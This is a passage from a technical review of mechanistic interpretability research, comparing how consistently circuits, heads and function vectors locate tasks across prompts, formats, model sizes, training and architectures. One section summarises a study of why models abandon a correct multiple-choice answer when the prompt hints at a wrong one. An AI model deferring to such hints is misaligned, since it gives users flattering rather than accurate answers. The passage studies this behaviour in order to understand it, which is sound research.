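Circuits of whole components are consistent but not specific, while the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results. In Gemma 2 2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons.

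The neuron circuit for IOI was an exception, because removing it left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Results from the feature circuits may explain this. Removing the 256 features that most IOI prompts share had no effect on accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, but removing each prompt's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit built from the neurons or features that recur across prompts may therefore leave out the ones that solve the task.

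The 0.7-point gap for components needs more cautious interpretation because these circuits contain so many MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit for one prompt has 24 components, and on average 20 or more of them are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits with 20 each must share at least 14. Some of the Gemma circuits for logical expressions and IOI were identical. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks.

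A model without most of its MLP blocks probably can't do any of these tasks. If removing any of the six circuits reduces accuracy to zero or to guessing, the specificity gap will be close to zero even if the circuits also contain task-specific parts. The results for the smallest circuits partly support this explanation. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of components, about seven in Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Having so many MLP blocks in the circuits also makes necessity hard to test. The random control set has to come from outside the circuit, but the addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains every MLP block, so the control can't be a fair match.

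It is also unclear why Li and Subramani found so much overlap between tasks, with an average of 0.56 for components under EAP-IG, when Hanna and colleagues found little. Hanna and colleagues mainly compared edges, which overlap less than components, but most pairs of tasks still had low overlap when they repeated the analysis with whole components. How the two studies scored answers may explain part of the difference. Li and Subramani used the log probability of the right answer, which also rises when a component makes any answer of the right type more likely, such as any number or any option letter. For most of their tasks, Hanna and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, which cancels out such effects.

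A shared answer format can also produce overlap. Under RelP, the circuits for multiple-choice questions about colours overlapped with those for the science questions by 0.46 to 0.86, depending on the model. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with heads that matter for both symbolic and ordinary-language problems. Both kinds of problem require a yes or a no, so the heads may help produce the answer rather than process the evidence.

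### When two methods disagree

For the same model and task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by 0.23 on average. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Switching methods therefore changed the list of components more than switching tasks did. The two methods' scores for individual components were weakly correlated, at 0.36.

EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which explains much of this. They make up 94 and 99 per cent of its circuits in the two Gemma models, while RelP's circuits in the same models contain many attention heads. The direction of the patching may be another reason. In Li and Subramani's experiments, RelP estimates denoising by taking its gradient from the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averages gradients between the corrupted and clean prompts. Denoising favours late components, and RelP's circuits are later in the model than EAP-IG's.

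The experiments don't show which list is better. EAP-IG does much better on necessity, but it is also hardest to find a fair control for its circuits. Both methods support the contrast between components and neurons, so that finding is more reliable than any claim about which components a particular circuit contains.

### Does this contradict the maths heads?

Bair and colleagues found that removing the five maths heads from Llama 3.2 3B more than halved its maths score and hardly affected its scores on general benchmarks. Li and Subramani, however, found a specificity gap of −0.6 points in the same model. The two results come from very different experiments, so both could be right.

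The most important difference is in what they removed. Li and Subramani's circuits for this model have about 55 to 62 of its 700 components. Attention heads make up 51 to 74 per cent of each circuit, whereas Gemma's circuits consist mainly of MLP blocks. Each circuit still includes at least 16 of this model's 28 MLP blocks. Bair and colleagues left all the MLP blocks in place and removed less than 1 per cent of the heads.

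They also excluded universal heads before measuring specificity, while Li and Subramani kept everything that scored highly, including the components that all six circuits share in this model. One of these, the attention head L15H18, attends strongly to the digits in sums, to "true" and "false" in logical expressions and to the names in IOI. A general-purpose head that finds the important words in any prompt would be necessary for all of these tasks without being specific to any of them.

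Bair and colleagues measured specificity by removing one set of heads and comparing the damage across tasks, whereas the specificity gap compares the damage to one task from removing different circuits. A set of heads can do well on the first measure and badly on the second if the other tasks' circuits also contain something that maths depends on, such as the MLP blocks that calculate the answer.

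For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in the other's. For most tasks, this damaged the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more, which counts against the idea that task-specific heads were hidden among the shared components. The one exception was addition, which is also the task closest to what Bair and colleagues studied. There, the removal lowered accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. However, this method doesn't isolate what is unique to a task, because components that are in the addition circuit but not in the IOI circuit may still be in the other four circuits.

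The two studies are therefore compatible, at least for arithmetic. A better test would be to recalculate the specificity gap using only the attention heads from each of Li and Subramani's circuits, excluding any that appear in several circuits.

### Shared computation without shared neurons

Tasks may also share an algorithm while using different components. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested this with questions about cycles, such as which day is two days after Wednesday. Seven of their nine kinds of cycle worked well enough to analyse in Qwen 2.5 7B. For each, they searched one layer's MLP neurons for a small set that could do the layer's share of the task when the layer's other neurons were set to zero. The median overlap between two of these sets was only 0.122.

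They then checked whether the neurons used for one task could also be used for another. For example, while the model answered a question about months, they zeroed the neurons in the weekday circuit. They then patched in those neurons' activations from a weekday question that started at about the same point in its cycle. They measured the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, in logits. Their score, $R$, is the share of the lead lost by zeroing that the patch restores. If zeroing the neurons reduces the lead from 4.0 to 1.0 and the patch brings it back to 2.5, $R$ is 0.5.

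The patch worked much better when both questions required the same shift. Activations from "two days later" repaired "two months later" far better than activations from "one day earlier" did. The difference in $R$ averaged 0.651 over 42 ordered pairs of tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). Both patches came from the same neurons and the same source task, so the difference must depend largely on the shift. This is evidence that the tasks share a computation, which comparing their lists of neurons would not have revealed.

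The low overlap may make the circuits look more separate than they are. The experiment only works if zeroing the weekday neurons makes the model worse at months, and Desai and Pendharkar left out the prompts on which it had almost no effect. So these neurons matter for months, even though few of them are in the months circuit. The search looked for the smallest set that was good enough, and if many neurons do similar work, it could easily pick different ones for two tasks that use them all. To judge whether 0.122 is low, we would need to know the overlap between two sets found separately for the same task.

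## Does the location hold when the prompt changes?

Changing the prompt can change the circuit that a search finds, even if the task stays the same. The model may rely on different heads for the new prompt, or on the same heads writing something different into the residual stream. The model may also work exactly as before, and the search may have picked different parts only because several sets of parts meet its criteria.

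### Rare words and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides a baseline for judging overlap between circuits, because it repeats each search on new prompts of the same kind. In its copying task, the model gets five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to continue with the sixth. The words come from one of four frequency bands in the training data or, as a control, from a mixture of all four. Running ACDC on three separate draws of words for each of these five conditions, in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gives 75 circuits.

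Redrawing the words changes the circuit almost as much as switching to a different band does. In the largest model, the average overlap is 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference ranges from 0.013 to 0.032 across all five models. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

The paper then tests whether the edges that differ do different work. It starts with the edges that appear in all five conditions, adds the edges that appear in only one, and measures how much accuracy rises:

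$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other four conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition the edges came from}}$$

If the extra edges were specialised for rare words, this ratio would be close to 0. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the extra edges raise accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. Adding the same number of random edges raises accuracy by only 1 point. The ratio is at least 0.93 in the other models, except for the smallest, which is bad at the task and has a ratio of 0.81.

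The paper normally neutralises the rest of the model with values from a corrupted prompt, and these figures depend somewhat on that choice. When it uses averages instead, the ratios range from 0.66 to 0.96, but the advantage on the edges' own condition is no longer statistically significant in any model.

Used alone, the edges found in all five conditions keep only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model. But a bigger core, made of the edges found in at least three conditions, recovers at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. An edge can belong to this core and still be missing from two of the five conditions, whose circuits work without it. The model therefore seems to have several interchangeable routes for the same information, and small differences between prompts decide which ones ACDC keeps. (Earlier work that the paper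 cites found many equally valid circuits in toy networks.)

Another experiment swaps the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output follows the swapped-in prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts come from the same band. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the swap works best in the last few layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, however the model arrived at it.

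### Edges or whole components?

Researchers can test a circuit of edges in two ways. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes two of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps those two connections and corrupts the other 48. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the edges found in all five conditions give an accuracy of about 12 per cent at the edge level and about 97 per cent at the source level. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this difference inflation and recommends edge-level evaluation as the main test, because the source-level score includes the effect of connections that the search rejected.

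That is right for a claim about which connections matter. But many claims about location only list heads and MLP blocks, and the source-level score is the relevant one for those. By that score, the components shared by all five conditions are nearly enough for copying in the largest model. The paper's analysis of individual heads supports this. Every head it classifies as an induction head in Pythia 1B has edges in the shared core, as do seven of the eight in Pythia 410M. For literal copying, then, the same heads matter whether the words are rare or common, and the circuits differ mainly in the connections between components.

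### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

To check that its tests can detect separate mechanisms, the paper applies them to small transformers trained to have two. If a prompt starts with one cue token, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy what came after it. If the prompt starts with the other cue token, the model has to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training.

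Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads from the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks did the reverse. In the usual tests on these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

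So the tests can distinguish two mechanisms that run through different kinds of component, but subtler differences would be harder to detect. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC also keeps or deletes an edge at every token position at once, so the tests could miss a difference between two bands that use the same edge at different positions.

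### New sentence templates

After dealing with two other sources of variation, Wu and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt's structure changes as well as its words. They found that the circuits for two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small had almost no overlap.

One is the sample of prompts. EAP-IG can find a different circuit when researchers draw a new sample from the same dataset. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem with a method called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). Instead of multiplying an activation's total change by the average gradient, CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step:

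$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{x^k}\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

$x^k$ is the input after $k$ of the $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and $a^k$ is the activation at that point. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 1.0, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 0.2. EAP-IG gives a score of 0.6, while CEAP gives 0.92, which is closer to the activation's real contribution. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's.

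The other source is the faithfulness score, which can vary widely from sentence to sentence. On one sentence, a circuit with 31 edges scored within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but with more edges the score was off by about 80. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores mostly come from sentences where the full model's output hardly changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the full model's score shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, though the shifts differ by only 0.20. An extreme score on one sentence therefore doesn't mean that the model handles that sentence differently.

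Grammar might explain the two groups of agreement templates, though neither problem does. In "The key from the cabinets", the next verb agrees with "key", so the model has to carry the subject's number past another noun. In "The keys that the cabinet", the next verb agrees with "cabinet", which is already the last word. If the two groups follow this division, their different circuits aren't surprising, because only one group requires moving the number from an earlier position.

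The copying experiments show that low overlap alone doesn't prove that two circuits compute different things. But when Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on one sentence and patched it in another to encourage plural verbs, the model became more likely to choose singular verbs. This shows that a circuit can have the opposite of its intended effect on a new prompt, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

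Researchers also tested models trained with most of their weights at zero, hoping that smaller circuits would be more general. Overlap between templates increased, but so did overlap between different tasks, so they saw no clear sign that the models were merging their mechanisms for the same task.

The agreement circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* held up much better on new templates. It consists of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia 1B. Ten of the neurons respond to plural subjects, the head carries the subject's grammatical number to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs.

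The paper tests this by replacing the circuit's activations in one sentence, such as "The key to the cabinet", with those from a paired sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet". It then measures how far the model's preference shifts from one verb form towards the other, as a share of the full difference between the two sentences. The shift was 83 per cent on the original template, 89 and 80 per cent on sentences with two kinds of relative clause, and 82 per cent on sentences from Wikipedia.

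With an adverb before the verb, as in "The key to the cabinet often", the swap's effect was only 42 per cent. The swap had reversed the model's preference on the original template, but here the model still slightly preferred the original verb form. The paper suggests that the last eight neurons may be specific to predictions immediately after a noun. If so, the neurons that detect a plural subject and the head that carries the number could still work the same way, and only the last stage would need replacing.

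The activations also transfer between templates. Activations from a sentence with a relative clause shifted the verb preference in the original template by 95 to 97 per cent, so these components seem to represent number in much the same way in both kinds of sentence. Activations from sentences with no noun between the subject and the verb transferred less well, shifting the preference in the other templates by 53 to 59 per cent.

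This is good evidence that one circuit can serve several templates, but it doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues. In all the templates that the agreement circuit handles well, the verb agrees with the main subject, so the task is the same.

### One concept in three formats

A user can ask for an antonym through English examples, French examples or a multiple-choice question. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether function vectors stay the same across these formats. The tests covered seven concepts, including antonyms, past tenses, and causes and effects, with 50 prompts for each concept in each format. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

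They found the FV heads by patching, much as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged the effects over all three formats. Then they compared function vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, even though most of these pairs involved different concepts. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles if one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice question. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers in multiple-choice questions don't fully explain the difference.

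Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than simply "antonym". They argue that cosine similarity would reveal any shared representation of the concept, but a strong format signal could hide one. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part and a concept part, with all the different parts at right angles, and the format part accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length. Two vectors then have a similarity of 0.90 if they share only the format, but only 0.10 if they share only the concept, even when their concept parts are identical. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing them would be a better test.

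There is some evidence that part of the signal carries over. In Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues patched average head outputs from one format into corrupted prompts in another. The table shows the largest rise in the probability of the right answer from patching any one head, and how many of the five most effective heads were among the original top five FV heads.

| Outputs from | Patched into | Largest effect | Original FV heads in top five |
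|---|---|---|---|
| French examples | English examples | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English examples | 0.23 | 3 |
| English examples | French examples | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | French examples | 0.12 | 4 |
| English examples | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French examples | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

Patching a head's output from a multiple-choice prompt into an open-ended one can help the model, so the two formats must share some signal. Patching in the other direction hardly helps. The effects in the last two rows are only 0.01 and 0.02, so they are also weak evidence about which heads matter.

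In separate rankings for each format, only three heads made the top ten in all three. Six of the top ten for multiple choice were on neither of the other lists. Some FV heads therefore matter in every format, but multiple-choice questions also rely on heads specific to that format, which makes sense because the model has to compare the options and pick a letter.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

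Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a concept in the same way in every format. Patching can't find these directly, because it measures a head's effect on the answer and not what its output has in common across prompts. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they took its output on all 1,050 prompts and calculated the similarity of every pair of outputs. They then checked whether the pairs with the same concept were the most similar:

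$$\text{score}(a) = \rho\Big(\cos\big(a(p),\, a(q)\big),\; \mathbb{1}\left[\text{$p$ and $q$ show the same concept}\right]\Big)$$

Here $a(p)$ is the output of head $a$ on prompt $p$, the second term is 1 if the concepts match and 0 if they don't, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all pairs of prompts. A head gets a high score if, for example, its outputs on antonym prompts are similar across prompt formats and differ from its outputs on plural prompts. A concept vector is the sum of the top heads' outputs.

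Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, as expected, since the heads were chosen for this property. The more informative result is that these heads are mostly not FV heads. In all four models, the top ten heads of each kind had at most one in common. The two kinds are still related, though. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the top 100 of each kind shared 39 heads, about three times the number expected by chance.

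For a fairer test, they tried to steer the models with both kinds of vector. They gave a model three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two examples of English-to-French translation and a new word. Models usually continued with the translation. The experimenters then added a vector for the first concept to the residual stream at the last token. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B originally gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. These are the largest increases after steering, in percentage points:

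| Vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | "su" and "dou", which start French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector had a slightly stronger effect when the new prompt's format matched that of the prompts it was extracted from. When the formats differed, it also made the model use the original format. Concept vectors had more consistent but usually smaller effects across formats. Their effect also depended on the language of the prompt. When the examples were in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts made Llama 3.1 70B more likely to produce Spanish antonyms.

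Concept vectors had very little effect on prompts without examples, and patching never identified their heads, even across formats. The vectors seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt, but not to start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may recognise the task while the FV heads carry it out, or that the concept heads may be a backup, but they didn't test either idea. Removing the concept heads on ordinary few-shot prompts, with and without the FV heads, would help to decide between them.

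### Instructions instead of examples

Chatbot users often give an instruction and no examples. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for the representation of instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym" in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They ran a model on an instruction followed by a question and saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token. They then replaced the instruction with a filler token and ran the model again, patching the saved stream into the filler's position.

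Patching certain layers raised the rank of the right answer, so the model must already have encoded the task before it read the question. The researchers call the patched vectors instruction vectors. They also created 200 rephrasings of each instruction, and a simple classifier could identify the task from the vectors more than 98 per cent of the time. The representation therefore seems fairly robust to rewording.

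Patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The main score, which is 1 divided by the answer's rank, could explain some of this. If either patch alone moves the answer from rank 100 to 10, the score rises by 0.09, but if both together move it to rank 1, the score rises by 0.99. However, Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern with logits. The pattern resembles the AND arrangement of two heads, so patching one layer at a time could miss layers that matter.

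To find out how the model uses these vectors, they traced paths from each token to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models, following only the token each head attended to most. The heads on the important paths were nearly the same across instructions in the first four layers, then began to differ. They conclude that an instruction vector selects which circuit the later layers use. The tracing involved no interventions, so it shows that different instructions are associated with different heads, but not that the vector causes the difference. Patching in the vector for another instruction and checking whether the later heads change would test this directly.

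The important position can also move with the wording. One instruction had two sentences: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The most important paths started at its first full stop rather than its last.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, at a different position from the one where researchers extract function vectors, so their results can't show whether instructions and examples rely on the same heads. They cite a 2025 comparison by Davidson and colleagues, who found that the two kinds of prompt use different but overlapping heads, and that the resulting task representations work better together. If that is right, the FV heads found with examples are only part of what a model uses when someone asks it for an antonym without giving examples.

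## Does the location hold across models, sizes and training?

It is hard to name the same location in different models because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 3 and 7 along with their weights would not change what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in two models trained from different random weights, even if the models share a design and training text.

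Head numbers carry over when developers build one model from another. The two maths heads, L16H21 and L15H13, have the same numbers in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which would be very unlikely if Meta had trained the second model from scratch.

### What can be compared?

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They can do the same thing (function), sit at a similar depth (position), form at the same point in training (development), work with the same kinds of components (relations), or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights (configuration). Two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same, and the other correspondences add confidence.

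The paper examines where and when previous-token heads form in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each. In nearly all of these models, attention to the previous token rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The heads' positions varied more, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. These results come from attention patterns alone, so they don't establish that the heads have the same effect on the output.

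Relative depth (the layer number divided by the total number of layers) is still a useful rough guide to location. In the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads were generally in the early-middle layers.

Researchers can also compare the shape of a circuit, meaning its stages, their order and how much redundancy it has. The symbolic circuit has the same three stages in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, but uses different heads. Circuits may share only some of these features. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) patches groups of neurons in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven questions that each involve a chain of facts. In every model, the patch flipped the answer to six of the seven questions, while patching random neurons flipped none. But redundancy differed, as one question in Qwen, four in Llama and five in Gemma had at least two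 non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each flip the answer.

### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks, including IOI and subject-verb agreement, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They did this at up to 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training.

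Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it up. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant.

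To find out whether the IOI algorithm also survived, Tigges and colleagues checked three links in the circuit at each stage of training: from the name movers and similar heads to the output, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the heads that detect repetition to the S-inhibition heads. They measured each link as

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads of the expected type}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could feed the same target}}$$

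Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly stable in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The share was above 70 per cent for the last link and generally above 50 per cent for the others. The expected types of head therefore remained the main contributors, though other components could account for a substantial part of the earlier links.

The circuits weren't identical across sizes. Pythia 160M had no duplicate-token heads, but the larger models did. Heads with the same function can also have opposite effects on the task in different models. The negative name movers make GPT-2 small worse at IOI, but similar heads in Pythia help, because both names are already likely by the time these heads act, and the heads suppress the name that occurs more often.

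Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components in the circuit. This is partly expected, since larger models have more components to include (Pythia 160M has 144 heads and Pythia 1.4B has 384). All of this evidence comes from one model family trained on the same data, and from tasks that even small models can do. Tigges and colleagues expected that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

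Some of Pythia's induction heads become FV heads, so later work supports the finding that heads change roles. Later work also covers fine-tuning, which Tigges and colleagues left out. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." They patched in heads' outputs from the same question without the hint. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, patching eight heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switched answers, compared with at most 8 per cent for random heads.

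They then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. Patching the eight heads they had found in Meta's chat version reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the new model's switched answers. The two models share only the base model, so the location must largely predate the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning seems to change how the model uses these heads. In Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, made the models more susceptible to hints. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the models from before and after this stage, in the six layers below the heads that read the hint. This moved each model 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's susceptibility. The same heads can therefore still be the relevant ones after fine-tuning, even if the behaviour they support gets stronger or weaker. The result applies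 mainly to multiple-choice questions, as these heads played only a modest role when models answered freely.

### An early test at 70 billion parameters

In 2023, most circuits had been found in models about the size of GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, an unreleased Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it picks the letter of the right answer to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When it had to give a letter, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, about chance, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68 per cent. They therefore couldn't have studied this ability in the smaller model.

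They first calculated how much each component adds directly to the logit of the right letter. Forty-five components, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. Patching in the activations of all 45 from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on that question. But these components are only the output end of the circuit, and the prompts came from six subjects that Chinchilla is especially good at.

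The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. They depend on an earlier head, L24H18, which brings information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the correct letter heads find the right letter using a feature like "the third item in the list". They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss of performance. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, patching the heads' attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to rely partly on an item's place in the list and partly on the familiar letters.

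The methods scaled, and researchers have since patched several other models of this size, including Llama 3.1 70B on the ABA and ABB rules. Smaller models can also answer multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B answers them well, although Chinchilla 7B failed, which Lieberum and colleagues suggested was because such questions were rare in its training data. Llama 3.1 8B divides the work similarly to Chinchilla 70B, with one head that gathers information about the options and another, L17H24, that picks the letter. L17H24 is about halfway through its model, as is Chinchilla 70B's strongest correct letter head, L40H62.

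*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies Llama 3.1 70B, but path patching took so much compute at that size that the paper checks how well its findings generalise in Gemma 2 2B instead.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values but keep separate queries, which saves memory when the model generates text. With $h$ query heads and $n$ sets of keys and values, the output of head $i$ is

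$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}, \qquad r = \frac{h}{n}$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. In Qwen 2.5 7B, each layer has 28 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values, so $r$ is 7.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in far fewer heads than standard attention does, and that this design matters more than model size. The paper bases this on comparing Pythia, which uses standard attention, with Qwen 2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. The table shows how many ablations it took to damage each ability by 80 per cent. The last column uses facts that every model in the family knows.

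| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | no measurable ability | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The entry for factual recall in Qwen 2.5 0.5B is uncertain because the paper's table gives one ablation, while part of its text gives eight. Eight looks more likely. The intact model recalled 267 of the 493 facts (54.2 per cent), and ablating layers 0 and 4 together reportedly reduced accuracy to 12.7 per cent. That is 77 per cent damage, so ablating a single head in layer 4 is unlikely to have caused 80 per cent. The figure matters because Venkatesh describes a sudden transition from eight ablations to one as Qwen models get larger. If the correct number is one, only the layer changes as the models get larger.

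The gap between the families is large, but the ablations aren't equivalent. Each ablation in Pythia removes one head, while each in Qwen removes a set of values shared by six or seven query heads, and with it the output of all of them. The five top-scoring IOI heads in Qwen 2.5 1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share the same values, so removing any one of them removes them all. On induction, six ablations in Qwen 2.5 7B could remove up to 42 of its 784 query heads (5.4 per cent), or fewer if some of the six fell in the same group, compared with 28 of 1,024 (2.7 per cent) in Pythia 6.9B. Counted by query heads removed, Qwen's circuits may not be more concentrated than Pythia's.

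The single "head" that IOI and factual recall depend on in the two larger Qwen models is also in layer 0. Researchers have found universal heads in early layers, so removing this one might damage almost any task. Venkatesh's control, which removed random heads from the middle layers, doesn't test for this, but running the ablated models on unrelated tasks would. The objection is weaker for induction, because the heads with high induction scores in Qwen are in the middle and later layers.

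Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their data, tokenizers and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention. The prompts for factual recall differed too, with questions for Qwen and unfinished sentences for Pythia. Grouped-query attention also doesn't always produce a concentrated circuit. Qwen 2.5 14B uses it, but Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of hints was spread over more heads in that model than in Qwen 2.5 7B.

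A fair test would be to train two models on the same data, one with each kind of attention, and ablate their query heads one at a time. This is possible even with grouped-query attention. Wessel, for example, separately patched the output that each query head computed from the shared values.

Another memory-saving design, multi-head latent attention, compresses the information for every head's keys and values into one short vector. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12, and they suggest that the shared vector forces induction heads into one layer. But they trained no standard model for comparison and identified the heads from attention patterns without patching them. The heads' induction scores, measured on short children's stories, were only 0.19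 to 0.25.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace each MLP block with a large set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This creates a problem for patching, because a tiny change in one layer can change which experts a later router picks. If the router scores expert X at 2.01 and expert Y at 2.00 and can pick only one of them, a small shift in either score can send the token to Y instead.

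In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which use eight experts per layer from pools of 256 and 128 respectively. They replaced experts in up to three layers and measured how the answer's lead over a competing token changed. They then tried to predict that change from gradients and second derivatives at five points between the original experts and their replacements, a method related to attribution patching but more elaborate.

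The predictions were often poor, and using twenty points instead of five barely helped. But when Xu and colleagues forced later layers to keep their original experts, the prediction error fell by about 99 per cent in both models. The replacements still had, on average, more than 90 per cent of their usual effect. Almost all of the error therefore came from later routers switching experts, which a gradient can't capture.

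Their own method estimates these switches and reduces the error by 22 to 63 per cent, depending on the model and the questions. At present it takes more compute than running the interventions, so for a handful of components in a mixture-of-experts model, actual patching is more efficient as well as more accurate. They replaced only experts, so it isn't clear how large the error would be for attention heads.

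### Models that look at images or reason step by step

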